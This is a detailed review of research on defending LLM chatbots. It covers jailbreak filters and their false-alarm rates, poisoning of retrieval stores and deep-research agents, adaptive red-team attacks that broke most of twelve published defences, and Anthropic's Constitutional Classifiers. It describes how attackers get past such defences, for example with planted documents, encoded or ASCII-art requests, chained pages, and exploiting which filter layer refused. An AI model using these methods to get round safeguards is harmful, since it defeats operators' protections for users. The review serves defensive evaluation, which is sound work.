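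In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the term "pseudo-malicious prompts" for harmless messages that look harmful, such as a shop owner's question about which shoplifting methods to watch for. Many detectors flag this question because of its alarming words. The paper reports false positives on these prompts separately from those on everyday ones. In a test on Llama 2 7B, the researchers' detector, which reads a model's internal signals, flagged 2% of the pseudo-malicious prompts and 5% of the everyday ones. Either rate can therefore be higher, so a tester has to measure both.

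Suppose that 10,000 of the million messages are harmless questions about dangerous topics and that Llama Guard flags 6% of these but only 0.1% of the other harmless messages. The filter would then raise about 1,600 false alarms, and 38% of its flags would be attacks. This result depends mostly on how often customers raise dangerous topics and how often the filter flags other harmless messages, neither of which the laboratory test measures.

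Measuring a very low false positive rate takes many harmless prompts. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a comparison of 33 filters, used 300 plainly harmless requests. The best specialised filter, Qwen3Guard, flagged none of them. At 95% confidence, its true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or nearly 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless messages. A developer can get a better estimate by running the filter on the shop's own traffic without blocking anything and having people read the flagged messages.

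### Delay and cost

A filter adds delay to every message, including harmless ones. Xin and colleagues measured the average time for both checks on 417 Crescendo attacks. Their table gives 0.028 seconds for Llama Guard, 0.455 for OpenAI's filter, 7.22 for o3 and 40.67 for GradSafe, but their text gives the same numbers in milliseconds. Seconds must be correct for the two OpenAI systems, since a message could hardly travel to a remote server and back in half a millisecond.

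The paper describes the delay from most filters as minimal, which is fair for Llama Guard. But the main result depends on o3, which added seven seconds, and a customer would notice that. The o3 filter also cost $0.0096 per attack, or $9,600 for a million messages at that rate. Short questions about tea would probably cost less than these multi-turn attacks.

Newer filters are cheaper. Waibl and colleagues timed Qwen3Guard at 0.19 seconds per prompt. Checking a million prompts with it would cost about $129 one at a time, or about $4 in large batches. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b took 0.72 seconds per prompt and would cost $64 per million. GPT-5.2 took 1.1 seconds to check an answer, and checking a million answers would cost $950. The researchers sent the requests from one server in the United States, and their times for filters they ran themselves exclude network delay, so an operator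 elsewhere would measure different times.

Operators can control the cost by running every message through a fast filter and sending only the flagged ones to a slow filter. In the earlier example, o3 would check the 60,900 messages flagged by Llama Guard for about $585, instead of all the messages for $9,600. The slow filter could clear some false alarms, but it could not catch attacks that the fast one missed.

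Those missed attacks may need a slower check. In *Safety Context Injection*, Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026) propose two alternative filters, a quick one that reads the prompt once and a slow one that uses tools to gather evidence. Both reduced the success of five families of jailbreak, and the slow one worked better when a prompt was long or disguised its purpose. Either filter can block a request. If the request seems acceptable, the filter instead places a short risk report before it, so that the model can take the report into account.

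### How newer filters compare

Test results from 2026 support Xin and colleagues' finding that good filters catch most plain harmful requests, but the results for disguised requests are less favourable.

Waibl and colleagues compared specialised filters trained for safety with general-purpose models prompted to judge each text. On 1,100 plain harmful requests, the specialised filter Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% and the general-purpose model gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5%. Their false positive rates were 0.0% and 0.3%. The leading filters did about as well on harmful answers. The specialised filters were typically five times faster than the general-purpose models.

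An early run showed how a test can favour one filter by accident. Ministral 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral, scored about 97%, far above the other filters. The researchers had used another Mistral model to write some of the harmful requests, and they suspected that Ministral recognised that model's style. After a different model paraphrased those requests, Ministral's score fell to 94%, while the other filters' scores barely changed.

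In their jailbreak test, Waibl and colleagues applied 13 techniques to 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and added three other sets of jailbreaks. Including harmless requests in jailbreak wording shows whether a filter detects the harm or only the wording. The false positive rates of Xin and colleagues cannot show this because they come from plain prompts.

| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
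|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard (specialised) | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4% | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.7% | 14.4% |
| Ministral 14B | 68.3% | 9.7% |

The median false positive rate was 50.4% for the specialised filters and 14.2% for the general-purpose models. Many specialised filters evidently react to the form of a jailbreak, even when the request is harmless. Whether this counts as an error depends on the application. Rejecting a harmless question wrapped in an elaborate role-play matters little for a camping shop's chatbot, since few customers write that way, but it would matter much more for a chatbot used to write fiction.

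A more capable general-purpose model was usually no better at catching attacks, but it raised fewer false alarms. Between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, the false positive rate fell from 25.6% to 14.4%, while the detection rate rose by only about one percentage point. GPT-5.4 flagged fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.2 but missed more harmful ones. Waibl and colleagues ran the jailbreak test only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

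Some disguises remain difficult for almost every filter. The median filter caught only 11.6% of requests written in ASCII art, which forms large letters out of punctuation marks and other characters. This suggests that a filter may not be able to read everything the model can read. However, Waibl and colleagues did not test whether any model would have understood and answered these requests, so a missed detection may not lead to a harmful answer.

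Chang and colleagues did check the answers, using StrongREJECT as the judge. They selected the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers from ChatGLM3-6B, an older open model, and tested them against filters on both the input and the output. OpenAI's moderation service caught 45.5% of these jailbreaks, and Llama Guard 4 caught 64.8%.

The output check contributed little. Of the successful jailbreaks that the input check missed, the output check caught 3.1% with OpenAI's filter and 13.7% with Llama Guard 4. Xin and colleagues also found that OpenAI's output check added almost nothing against PAIR attacks on Qwen2.5.

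Llama Guard 4 missed roughly 30% of all the jailbreaks, but it flagged only about 0.1% of the 1,000 harmless prompts. At those rates, about 41% of its flags in the million-message example would be attacks, compared with 1.6% for the version that Xin and colleagues tested. But 0.1% of 1,000 is a single prompt, so the true false-alarm rate could easily be several times higher.

Chang and colleagues compared these products with their own defence, GuardrailAgent, which checks each message against a growing collection of known jailbreaks. It caught 88.5% of the successful attacks and flagged 1.6% of the harmless prompts. The collection came from widely used sets of published jailbreaks, which gave GuardrailAgent an advantage against published attacks. Its two checks together took about ten seconds. One row of the results contains an error, because it shows Llama Guard 4 catching fewer attacks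 on GPT-3.5 Turbo with both checks than with the input check alone.

The subject of a harmful request can affect whether a filter catches it as much as its disguise does. *ExpGuard* (2026) tested filters on harmful content from specialised professional fields. OpenAI's moderation service and several other widely used services scored between 0.3% and 0.6%, although OpenAI's had caught 77% of the plain harmful prompts in the test by Xin and colleagues. The study's own filter did far better, but its developers had trained it for those fields.

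### Long conversations, other languages and combined filters

Input filters easily caught Crescendo attacks in tests by Xin and colleagues, although the early messages in these attacks look innocent. Llama Guard let 4% of the cases pass on both GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and o3 let 1% pass. The researchers concluded that the harmful intent remains visible at the end of the conversation.

Llama Guard flagged 95% to 96% of the Crescendo inputs and 96% of the plain harmful prompts. OpenAI's filter flagged 76% and 77%, respectively, and GradSafe flagged 97% of both. The similar rates suggest that the filters received text that stated the harmful goal almost openly. If so, the results are weak evidence of how well a filter works when it checks each customer message separately as the conversation develops. Waibl and colleagues did not test multi-turn conversations, so their comparison cannot show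 this.

The evidence on other languages is also limited. One of the 13 techniques in *BELLS-O* translates the request into a language with little training data, but the main results combine it with other disguises. The translations were also hard to produce, and 74 failed the quality check even after five attempts.

No single filter was best at everything, which is a reason to combine them. In the tests by Chang and colleagues, PromptGuard caught every example of a well-known role-play jailbreak but none of the requests in an encoded form. Llama Guard 4 caught 49% of the role-play examples and all of the encoded requests. A chatbot that blocked a message when either filter flagged it would have stopped every example of both attacks, and its false positive rate would have been at most 0.7%, the sum of the two filters' rates.

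The rule for combining two filters matters more when they raise many false alarms. In the test by Xin and colleagues, Llama Guard flagged 6% of the harmless prompts and o3 flagged 14%. Blocking a prompt when either filter flags it would give a false positive rate between 14% and 20%. Blocking only when both flag it would give a rate of at most 6% and still catch at least 95% of the plain harmful requests. The exact figures depend on how often both filters make mistakes on the same prompts, which their separate totals do not show.

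*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit that did not involve jailbreaks, found that the filters Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge tended to agree with each other, while Llama Guard differed from both. Adding Llama Guard to Qwen3Guard may therefore produce more new detections than adding MD-Judge would, and probably more new false alarms too.

Combining filters that look for harmful content would still not stop an injection like the planted review. In a separate test of injections by Waibl and colleagues, PIGuard, a specialised detector, caught 92.1% of them and flagged 0.3% of the harmless texts. No general-purpose model caught more than 69.2%, but the researchers had asked these models to look for harm. Asking them to look for injected instructions might have narrowed the gap.

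## Laboratory tests of attacks through retrieved documents

A planted review can influence a chatbot only if the search program returns it, which depends on how the program ranks its stored texts.

### How a planted document reaches the model

A typical retrieval program converts every text in the store into an embedding, a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. It does the same with the question, then scores each text by how similar its embedding is to the question's. It gives the model the k texts with the highest scores, where the developer chooses k.

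Suppose the camping shop's developer sets k to 3. The three best genuine fragments for the tea question score 0.82, 0.79 and 0.74, and the planted review scores 0.76. The review takes third place and displaces the fragment that scored 0.74, which may have said how long the bottle keeps drinks hot. The model then reads two genuine fragments and the planted one. If the review had scored 0.73, it would have come fourth and changed nothing. The result is the same whether the store holds ten fragments or ten million, as long as no other genuine fragment scores above 0.76.

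In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) define two conditions for a successful attack. The retrieval condition requires the planted text to rank among the top k results for the question. The generation condition requires the text to lead the model to the attacker's answer once the model reads it. These conditions can conflict, because wording that raises a text's retrieval score may not change the model's answer.

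The researchers tested the idea on three public question sets, each with its own store of texts. They chose 100 factual questions from each set, picked a false answer for each and planted five texts per question. The simulated attacker could not read the store or query the model. The success rates below are for PaLM 2, a Google model of the time.

| Question set | Genuine texts in the store | Success rate |
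|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 91% |

The researchers planted five texts among millions, but k was also 5, so the planted texts could fill every place in the results. On Natural Questions, they filled 96% of the places on average, and the model received almost nothing else. Success fell when the researchers raised k above the number of planted texts, and also when they replaced some of the planted texts with genuine ones. The high success rates therefore apply to an attacker who can fill nearly the whole result list. A single bad review among three fragments is a weaker attack, and these figures do not measure how often it would work.

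Zou and colleagues also tried texts that met only one of the conditions. The next table gives the results for Natural Questions.

| Planted texts | Share of the five places filled | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Built only to rank high (two methods) | 99–100% | 1–3% |
| Tuned only to steer the model | 0% | 2% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| A plain false statement | 48% | 69% |
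| Built to meet both conditions | 96% | 97% |

Although plain false statements made up only about half of the retrieved texts, they succeeded on 69% of the questions, more than the explicit instructions did. On HotpotQA they succeeded every time, so the special construction offered no advantage there. An attacker may only need to write a relevant false statement and get it into the store.

The researchers counted an attack as successful whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply. When people checked the replies, the success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

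The attacks still mostly succeed when customers don't phrase a question exactly as the attacker expected, which they rarely do. When GPT-4 reworded the questions before the search, success rates fell by 6 to 12 percentage points but stayed at 79% or higher. A larger test casts more doubt on the original rates. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran 13 attacks on five standard question sets and ten expanded versions of them. The attacks did well on the standard sets but much worse on the expanded ones.

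### Harmful answers from harmless documents

*PANDORA* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an early test on a commercial product, reported jailbreaking OpenAI's custom chatbots through uploaded files in 64.3% of attempts with GPT-3.5 and 34.8% with GPT-4. However, the researchers had built the chatbots and supplied the files themselves. Later work found that retrieval can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody has planted a document.

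In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without retrieval. For retrieval, a search program ranked about 20 million Wikipedia paragraphs by the words they shared with the question and returned the top five. The researchers instructed the models to answer only from those paragraphs, and used Llama Guard 2 to evaluate the replies.

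The study reports separate rates for cases with safe paragraphs and cases with unsafe ones. The overall rates in the third column are averages of the two, weighted by how often each case occurred.

| Model | Unsafe replies without retrieval | Unsafe replies with retrieval | Unsafe replies when all five paragraphs were safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3% | 8.8% | 7.8% |
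| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 9.2% | 7.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.5% | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 8.4% | 6.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 3.5% | 13.7% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 12.8% | 11.4% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 8.7% | 22.0% | 19.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 37.1% | 35.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 38.5% | 38.8% | 36.7% |

Eight of the eleven models became clearly less safe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed little, and Zephyr, which had little safety training, answered many of the questions either way. Gemma's apparent safety is misleading because it often failed at the task, also refusing 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the paragraphs it was given.

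Unsafe paragraphs explain only a small part of the increase. They were retrieved for 5.3% of the questions, and Llama 3 8B had been given only safe paragraphs for about 82% of its unsafe replies. An and colleagues identified two patterns in a sample of such replies. Sometimes the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose, as when it used an article on countering climate change denial to write a speech promoting denial. At other times it added its own knowledge, despite the instruction to use only the paragraphs. The researchers suspect that safety training mostly covers direct questions and so doesn't extend to requests to summarise sources. Even one retrieved paragraph could change a model's behaviour considerably, and more paragraphs tended to make it less safe.

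The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A judge can easily label a refusal as safe, but a summary of encyclopedia text about malware is much harder to label, so Llama Guard 2 may have wrongly flagged more answers as unsafe in the runs with retrieval. The researchers also called a paragraph unsafe only if two judges agreed, which could have left some unsafe paragraphs in the safe group. All eleven models date from 2024 or earlier.

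Retrieval had the opposite effect on jailbreaks tuned to a particular model. An and colleagues used two methods that search automatically for text to add to a harmful question until the model complies. They tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3, each on 50 questions that the model had refused both with and without retrieval. On Llama, most of the jailbreaks found without retrieval failed once the prompt contained documents, regardless of how many. The search had tuned the added text to one exact input, and the documents changed that input. The success rate fell less on Mistral, the less safe model.

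Jailbreaks tuned with the documents already in the prompt did better, but they lost some of their effect in the final test. The search program receives the attacker's whole message, including the added text, so it returned different documents from those used in the tuning. Tests of a bare model may therefore underestimate how often a plain harmful question gets an answer and overestimate how often a finely tuned jailbreak works.

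### Systems that search in several steps

Newer products, such as the deep research agents that OpenAI and Google sell, run more than one search per question. A deep research agent splits a question into smaller ones, searches for each, and uses the results to choose further searches before it writes a report. *FORGE* (2026) points out that earlier poisoning attacks assume that a misleading passage has no influence on later searches. In a deep research agent, a planted document found early can change the search plan so that later searches retrieve more planted documents.

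Extra steps also give the agent more chances to discard a bad source. Zou and colleagues tried their planted texts on a simple agent that searched repeatedly, and the success rate fell to between 52% and 72%, depending on the question set. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *KidnapRAG*, found much lower rates for the same kind of text, between 0% and 10% across twelve combinations of agent, model and question set. The results aren't comparable because Zou and colleagues wanted a false answer to the question asked, while Choi and colleagues wanted a fixed harmful reply, which is harder to pass off as the result of research.

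A series of documents, each leading the agent to the next, raised the rate to between 23% and 78%. This attack assumes that the attacker can see the agent's searches, which some products display, and that the search engine indexes the planted pages.

Attacks could reduce the number of correct answers even when they failed to produce the attacker's intended reply. In one combination, the share of correct answers fell from 32% to 13%, although the attacker's reply appeared only 10% of the time. A tester who records only the attacker's success rate would miss most of the harm to the user.

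These experiments used fixed collections of documents, but on the open web a search may not find a particular page. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, measured how often it does. They ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open research systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, and found that the same publicly editable pages, many of them on Reddit, kept appearing for different questions on a topic. They then simulated an attack without changing the live web by taking a search result before it reached the agent and adding about 13 words that promoted an invented product or business.

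The researchers measured exposure, the share of runs in which the search returned the altered page, and mention, the share of reports that named the invented product or business. With one altered page per topic, Co-STORM's search returned that page in 60.6% of runs. The report repeated the promotion in about half of those runs, for an overall success rate of 30.7%. Exposure varied widely by topic. It was high for cancelling an internet subscription, which people discuss at length on forums, and near zero for weight-loss supplements.

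The study's abstract gives the share of reports that cite the planted text as 38% to 51%. In the body of the paper, these figures are mention rates, calculated only from runs in which the altered page had already appeared. The overall rate is lower, as the Co-STORM result shows. *Security of Deep Research Agents*, a later review by Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), repeats the figure as a share of all reports.

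The systems handled the altered page differently after retrieving it. Co-STORM took in every search snippet and cited the page in every exposed run. OmniThink kept only the passages most similar to the section it was writing, and named the invented product or business in 23% to 42% of exposed runs. Removing all user-written pages blocked the attack but made the reports worse.

Zhang and colleagues could only count citations for the commercial products, because a real attack would have required publishing false content. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's product. This suggests that Gemini Deep Research is more exposed, but does not establish it, because a product can read a page without citing it. Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of such agents and found none that had carried out a complete poisoning attack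 on a commercial product.

Luo and colleagues also ran 3,520 research sessions in an offline copy of the web. Planted instructions had almost no effect. Pages that contained no instructions but introduced an invented standard for comparing the options made the attacker's choice the top recommendation in 16% to 28% of reports. Injection detectors missed these pages because they contained no injected instructions. Prompt-based defences that mark untrusted text so the model ignores commands in it have the same gap. Telling the agent to verify its sources reduced the attack's success but also made the reports less useful. A defence that labelled material by its origin preserved the reports' quality until the researchers spread the planted content over several sites.

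Attackers can prepare for the obvious remedy, checking one source against another, by planting several pages that support each other. In one of the studies Luo and colleagues reviewed, agents became worse at recognising suspicious evidence when planted pages did this. Prompting the agents to be cautious made them check more, but they seldom corrected a claim they had already accepted.

### Keeping the question from the model that writes the answer

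All these attacks reach the answer through text that the final model reads. Cherubin and Paverd (2025), in *Highlight & Summarize*, propose limiting that text. Their design, developed at Microsoft, protects against hostile users and divides the work between two components:

1. The highlighter receives the customer's question and the retrieved documents and selects passages that answer it. An ordinary program then checks that each passage appears word for word in the documents, meets a minimum length and doesn't overlap with another.
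2. The summarizer receives only those passages. It guesses what question they answer and writes the reply.

For the tea question, the highlighter might copy the sentence about the bottle keeping drinks hot for six hours, and the summarizer would turn it into a reply. A customer who demands computer code can still cause the highlighter to make mistakes, but the demand doesn't reach the summarizer, which receives only text about bottles and writes a reply about them.

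Cherubin and Paverd tested the design with 1,028 attack prompts that had succeeded in an earlier public contest. Each was written to make the chatbot send an email without permission. Against an ordinary RAG chatbot, 81% of the prompts triggered the email tool. When the researchers gave the highlighter access to the tool, 93% triggered it, so the highlighter was no harder to manipulate than the ordinary chatbot. None of the prompts got the summarizer to use the tool.

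Those prompts were written for other systems, and an attacker who knows the design would try something else. The researchers offer a mathematical argument that limits what such an attacker can do. Because probabilities add up to one, a single input can have at most 1/β different answers that each occur with probability β or more. An attacker with P possible inputs can therefore reliably obtain at most P/β answers. A document of 1,000 words contains fewer than 50,000 continuous passages of up to 50 words. With β at 0.5 and one passage per reply, the attacker can choose among fewer than 100,000 answers. By comparison, someone who can type any 50 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10²⁰⁰ possible inputs.

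This limits the number of answers but not the harm that one of them can do. Suppose the shop's policy reads "Free shipping applies to orders above $100". The words "Free shipping applies to orders" form a continuous passage of five words, the minimum length in Cherubin and Paverd's example. If a customer can get the highlighter to stop there, the summarizer may state that everyone gets free shipping. A longer minimum would not rule this out, because the passage could begin in the previous sentence. The researchers discuss attacks of this type and show how the length rule blocks one of them, but they report no success rate for an attacker who keeps trying.

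The researchers compared the quality of answers from several highlighters and ordinary RAG on two question sets. One set, RepliQA, uses documents about invented people and events, so a model can't answer from memory. Two Steps, a highlighter that drafts an answer before it selects the passages, was correct on 95% of the RepliQA questions, against 94% for ordinary RAG. On a set of biomedical questions, the figures were 89% and 86%. A language model judged the answers. The evidence from direct comparisons is mixed. According to the paper's text, Two Steps has a higher Elo score (a ranking borrowed from chess) on both sets, but the paper's table shows a lower score on both, even though it also shows a larger share of wins for Two Steps. These results support, at most, the conclusion that Two Steps and ordinary RAG give answers of roughly equal quality.

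Two Steps declined only 1% of the questions that the documents could not answer, compared with 24% for ordinary RAG. Such questions made up about a tenth of RepliQA. This is a serious weakness, because a shop that adopted Two Steps to avoid false promises might end up making more of them. Another version, Structured, declined 40% and was still correct on about 94% of the answerable questions, which makes it a better choice for a shop. Both are much slower than ordinary RAG, which took 0.8 seconds per question. Two Steps took 8.7 seconds and Structured took 5.9.

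The design suits factual questions whose answers appear in the documents, such as those about policies and product specifications. It can't do tasks that depend on knowing what the customer wants done with the facts. In Cherubin and Paverd's example, an employee asks for the total of annual leave and public holidays. The summarizer would probably quote both numbers without adding them. For the same reason, a customer who asks for a reply in Spanish would probably get one in English.

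The design assumes that the operator has inspected and trusts every document, so it does not cover hostile ones. If the document store includes customer reviews, an honest question about tea could lead the highlighter to the planted review. The review's sentence about a better bottle from a rival shop passes the check because it is relevant and appears word for word in the document store. The summarizer then receives that sentence without the question or the rest of the page, so it has even less information than an ordinary model for judging whether the sentence is trustworthy.

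The operator can search the store in advance for dangerous passages, and the design makes this easier because only continuous passages can reach the summarizer. This is practical for policy pages that rarely change but less useful for reviews that arrive every day, especially if a planted review contains no instruction and reads like an ordinary customer's opinion.

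## Red-team exercises in which attackers adapt to the defence

Most of the laboratory results so far come from static attacks, which researchers write or collect in advance and run against a defence. A real attacker can study the defence, change the attack and try again. In a red-team exercise, people act as attackers to find a system's weaknesses, and the exercise is adaptive if they revise their attacks in response to the defence.

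Suppose the camping shop's developer collects 200 published injections and adjusts a filter until only two get through. The attack success rate is 1%, but the developer has measured only how well the filter recognises those 200 texts. If most of them share a few stock phrases, the filter may detect only those phrases and could miss a planted review that avoids them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, point out that developers often use known attacks both to build a defence and to test it, and that many of these attacks worked on models that are now old. In most uses of machine learning, a system fitted to known cases is still partly useful because new cases resemble the old ones, but an attacker looks for cases that don't.

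### What an adaptive test must specify

"We attacked it and it held" means little unless the tester describes the attacker. Four details matter most.

An attack's success rate can depend on what the attacker knows about the defence. Nasr and colleagues tested MELON, a defence that runs an AI agent twice, the second time without the user's real request, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool call in both runs. An automated attack that used no information about MELON succeeded in 76% of cases. The same kind of attack succeeded in 95% when it used full details of how MELON works.

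The feedback an attacker gets also makes a large difference. An attacker with complete access can inspect the model's parameters and internal calculations, while others may see only the probabilities behind each output, or only the finished reply. Unlike a customer typing into the shop's chatbot, the program Nasr and colleagues used to attack filters received the filter's confidence score after every attempt, which showed whether a change had helped.

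A report of the exercise should state the number of queries, because some automated methods use a great many. One well-known method makes 512 queries in each of 500 rounds, or 256,000 in all, to produce a single short piece of text. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail at all. They argue that a defence isn't secure if an attacker can overcome it with a day on ordinary rented hardware. An operator who closes accounts after a few flagged messages has reason to ask whether an attack can succeed before the account is closed.

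The last detail is the stopping rule, which may be the first success, a fixed number of rounds or the end of the tester's budget. A test that ends without a successful attack shows only that this attacker failed within this limit.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, published their study in October 2025. They attacked 12 published defences. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose the automated attack method they expected to work best.

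| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the boundary between trusted and untrusted text | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a specially tuned instruction to the prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to resist injections | 100% |
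| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter text with a separate classifier | above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text distracts a model from a secret task | above 80% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 76% to 95% |

The Data Sentinel figure is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task, so it isn't strictly a success rate. The tests also used different benchmarks, and Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these numbers. They checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out mistakes by the automatic judges.

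Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching take little effort to add because they change only the prompt. In the camping shop, Spotlighting would put special markers between the trusted text and the reviews, and Prompt Sandwiching would repeat the tea question after the last review. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with injections planted in the data. The adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time, compared with as little as 1% for the benchmark's own static attacks. Both defences are designed for injections that pull the model away from the user's task, so they help little when the injected text appears to belong to that task.

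The 1% attack success rate reported for Spotlighting on AgentDojo depends on the test used. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, ran one of AgentDojo's fixed attacks against GPT-4o. It succeeded in 58% of cases with no defence, 42% with Spotlighting and 28% when the application repeated the user's request. A developer who reads only the 1% figure could therefore be badly misled even before any attacker adapts.

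The filters did no better as a group. PIGuard, which caught 92.1% of the fixed injections in the comparison by Waibl and colleagues, was the hardest to bypass here but still failed in 71% of cases. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary business text, and a filter strict enough to flag them would also flag a lot of harmless text. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unskilled or opportunistic attackers.

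They also held an online competition with more than 500 human participants, who produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. On a selected set of scenarios, the static attack never succeeded, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it, so the result shows what a large crowd can find but is weak evidence of how likely one person with limited time is to succeed.

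Nasr and colleagues recommend that researchers who propose a defence first try to break it themselves, since they know best where it is weak. They should then release the code and make the defence easy for other people to query. Companies should tell their human red-teamers exactly which defences are in place. Automated attacks are a minimum requirement, and developers shouldn't tune a defence to pass them, because that would turn the adaptive test back into a static one.

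### Raising the attacker's effort in stages

The study by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, also from October 2025, shows how much protection remains as attackers try harder. Its main defence, the Sanitizer, is a language model placed between an agent and its tools. It receives the user's request and the tool's result, then copies out the result, omitting anything that looks like an injected instruction. In the shop, it would copy out the reviews but omit the sentence about recommending a rival. The researchers call it a firewall, after the programs that control network traffic. A second firewall, the Minimizer, removes private information the tool doesn't need from the agent's request before the tool receives it.

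The Sanitizer reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attack on GPT-4o from 58% to 0%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 74% of its tasks with the Sanitizer and 83% without it. The researchers also added attacks to τ-bench, a set of conversational tasks, and the Sanitizer again reduced the success rate to 0%. An injection detector did the same on τ-bench, but the agent then completed only 7% of its tasks, down from 52%.

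The paper's abstract describes the result as perfect security on four benchmarks, although 16% of attacks on one of them, Agent Security Bench, still counted as successes. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's design, which places the attacker's tools among those the agent has selected and counts any use of them as a successful attack. When the researchers let an undefended agent choose its own tools, the success rate fell from 74% to 9%, so the design had produced most of the apparent successes.

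They then attacked AgentDojo's messaging tasks in three stages, moving to the next stage only where the previous one had failed. The first stage used existing attacks. The second used seven kinds of deceptive text that resemble trustworthy data. In the third, a language model that knew the defence revised its attack for ten rounds. PromptArmor, the other defence in this test, uses a language model to find and delete injections. Each stage's column shows the additional successes as a share of all cases.

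| Defence | Existing attacks | Deceptive texts | Adaptive attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0.0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |

PromptArmor's published attack success rate on AgentDojo was 0.47%. Its low figure in the adaptive column doesn't mean it resisted adaptation, because only 28% of its cases were still unbroken before that stage, and the attacker broke an eighth of those. The Sanitizer still had 87.5% of its cases unbroken before the last stage, and the attacker broke a fifth of them.

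The Sanitizer is clearly the better of the two. The researchers attribute this to the fact that it rewrites the whole text, while PromptArmor has to locate the injection first. They also write that the Sanitizer showed a notable weakness only in the third stage, which is hard to reconcile with the 12.5% in the second. The 30% total applies to an attacker who stops after ten rounds. Nasr and colleagues didn't test the Sanitizer, so nobody has shown how it would perform against their longer searches.

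### Hiding which layer refused

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues showed in *STACK* (AAAI 2026) that an attacker can defeat layered filters one at a time, especially when the system reveals which layer refused.

They therefore advise operators to make all refusals look alike, for example by having the model write the refusal even when a filter made the decision. Response times can also reveal which layer refused a message, so the system should run each message through every stage even after an early stage has flagged it. This should add little computing in ordinary traffic if the filters flag few messages.

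McKenzie and colleagues also advise providers to restrict access to the filters. An attacker who can download a filter, or query a closely related one through a public moderation service, can practise attacks on it without using the real product. Training the filter on private data makes such practice less useful.

Uniform refusals would also make honest testing harder. McKenzie and colleagues report that the API for Claude Opus 4 showed which component had blocked a query, and their advice to make refusals uniform would hide that information from testers as well as attackers. Providers could solve this by giving approved testers the filter logs privately.

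### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has run the longest published series of human tests on one family of filters, its Constitutional Classifiers. The company trains them from a written set of rules, the constitution, which lists both permitted content, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model writes example questions and answers for each category. Anthropic adds translations, paraphrases and jailbroken versions, then trains the classifiers on the whole collection. The first generation had one filter for the input and one for the output. The output filter scored the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway through.

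*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first human test. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and offered up to $15,000. Participants received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and had to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across a whole subject. Universal jailbreaks are the concern because someone without training would need many correct answers to carry out a long technical process.

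The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent about 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 3,200 to 7,400, so they claim only "over 3,000". No participant obtained all ten answers at even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. One report seemed to succeed because a programming error let up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) reach the user after the output filter had correctly flagged the answer. The error was in the pipeline around the filter, so testing the filter alone could not have found it.

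That prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical. The better-known figures come from an improved version, which raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. Sharma and colleagues tested this version with automated attacks, so the thousands of hours of human testing and the small increase in refusals come from different systems.

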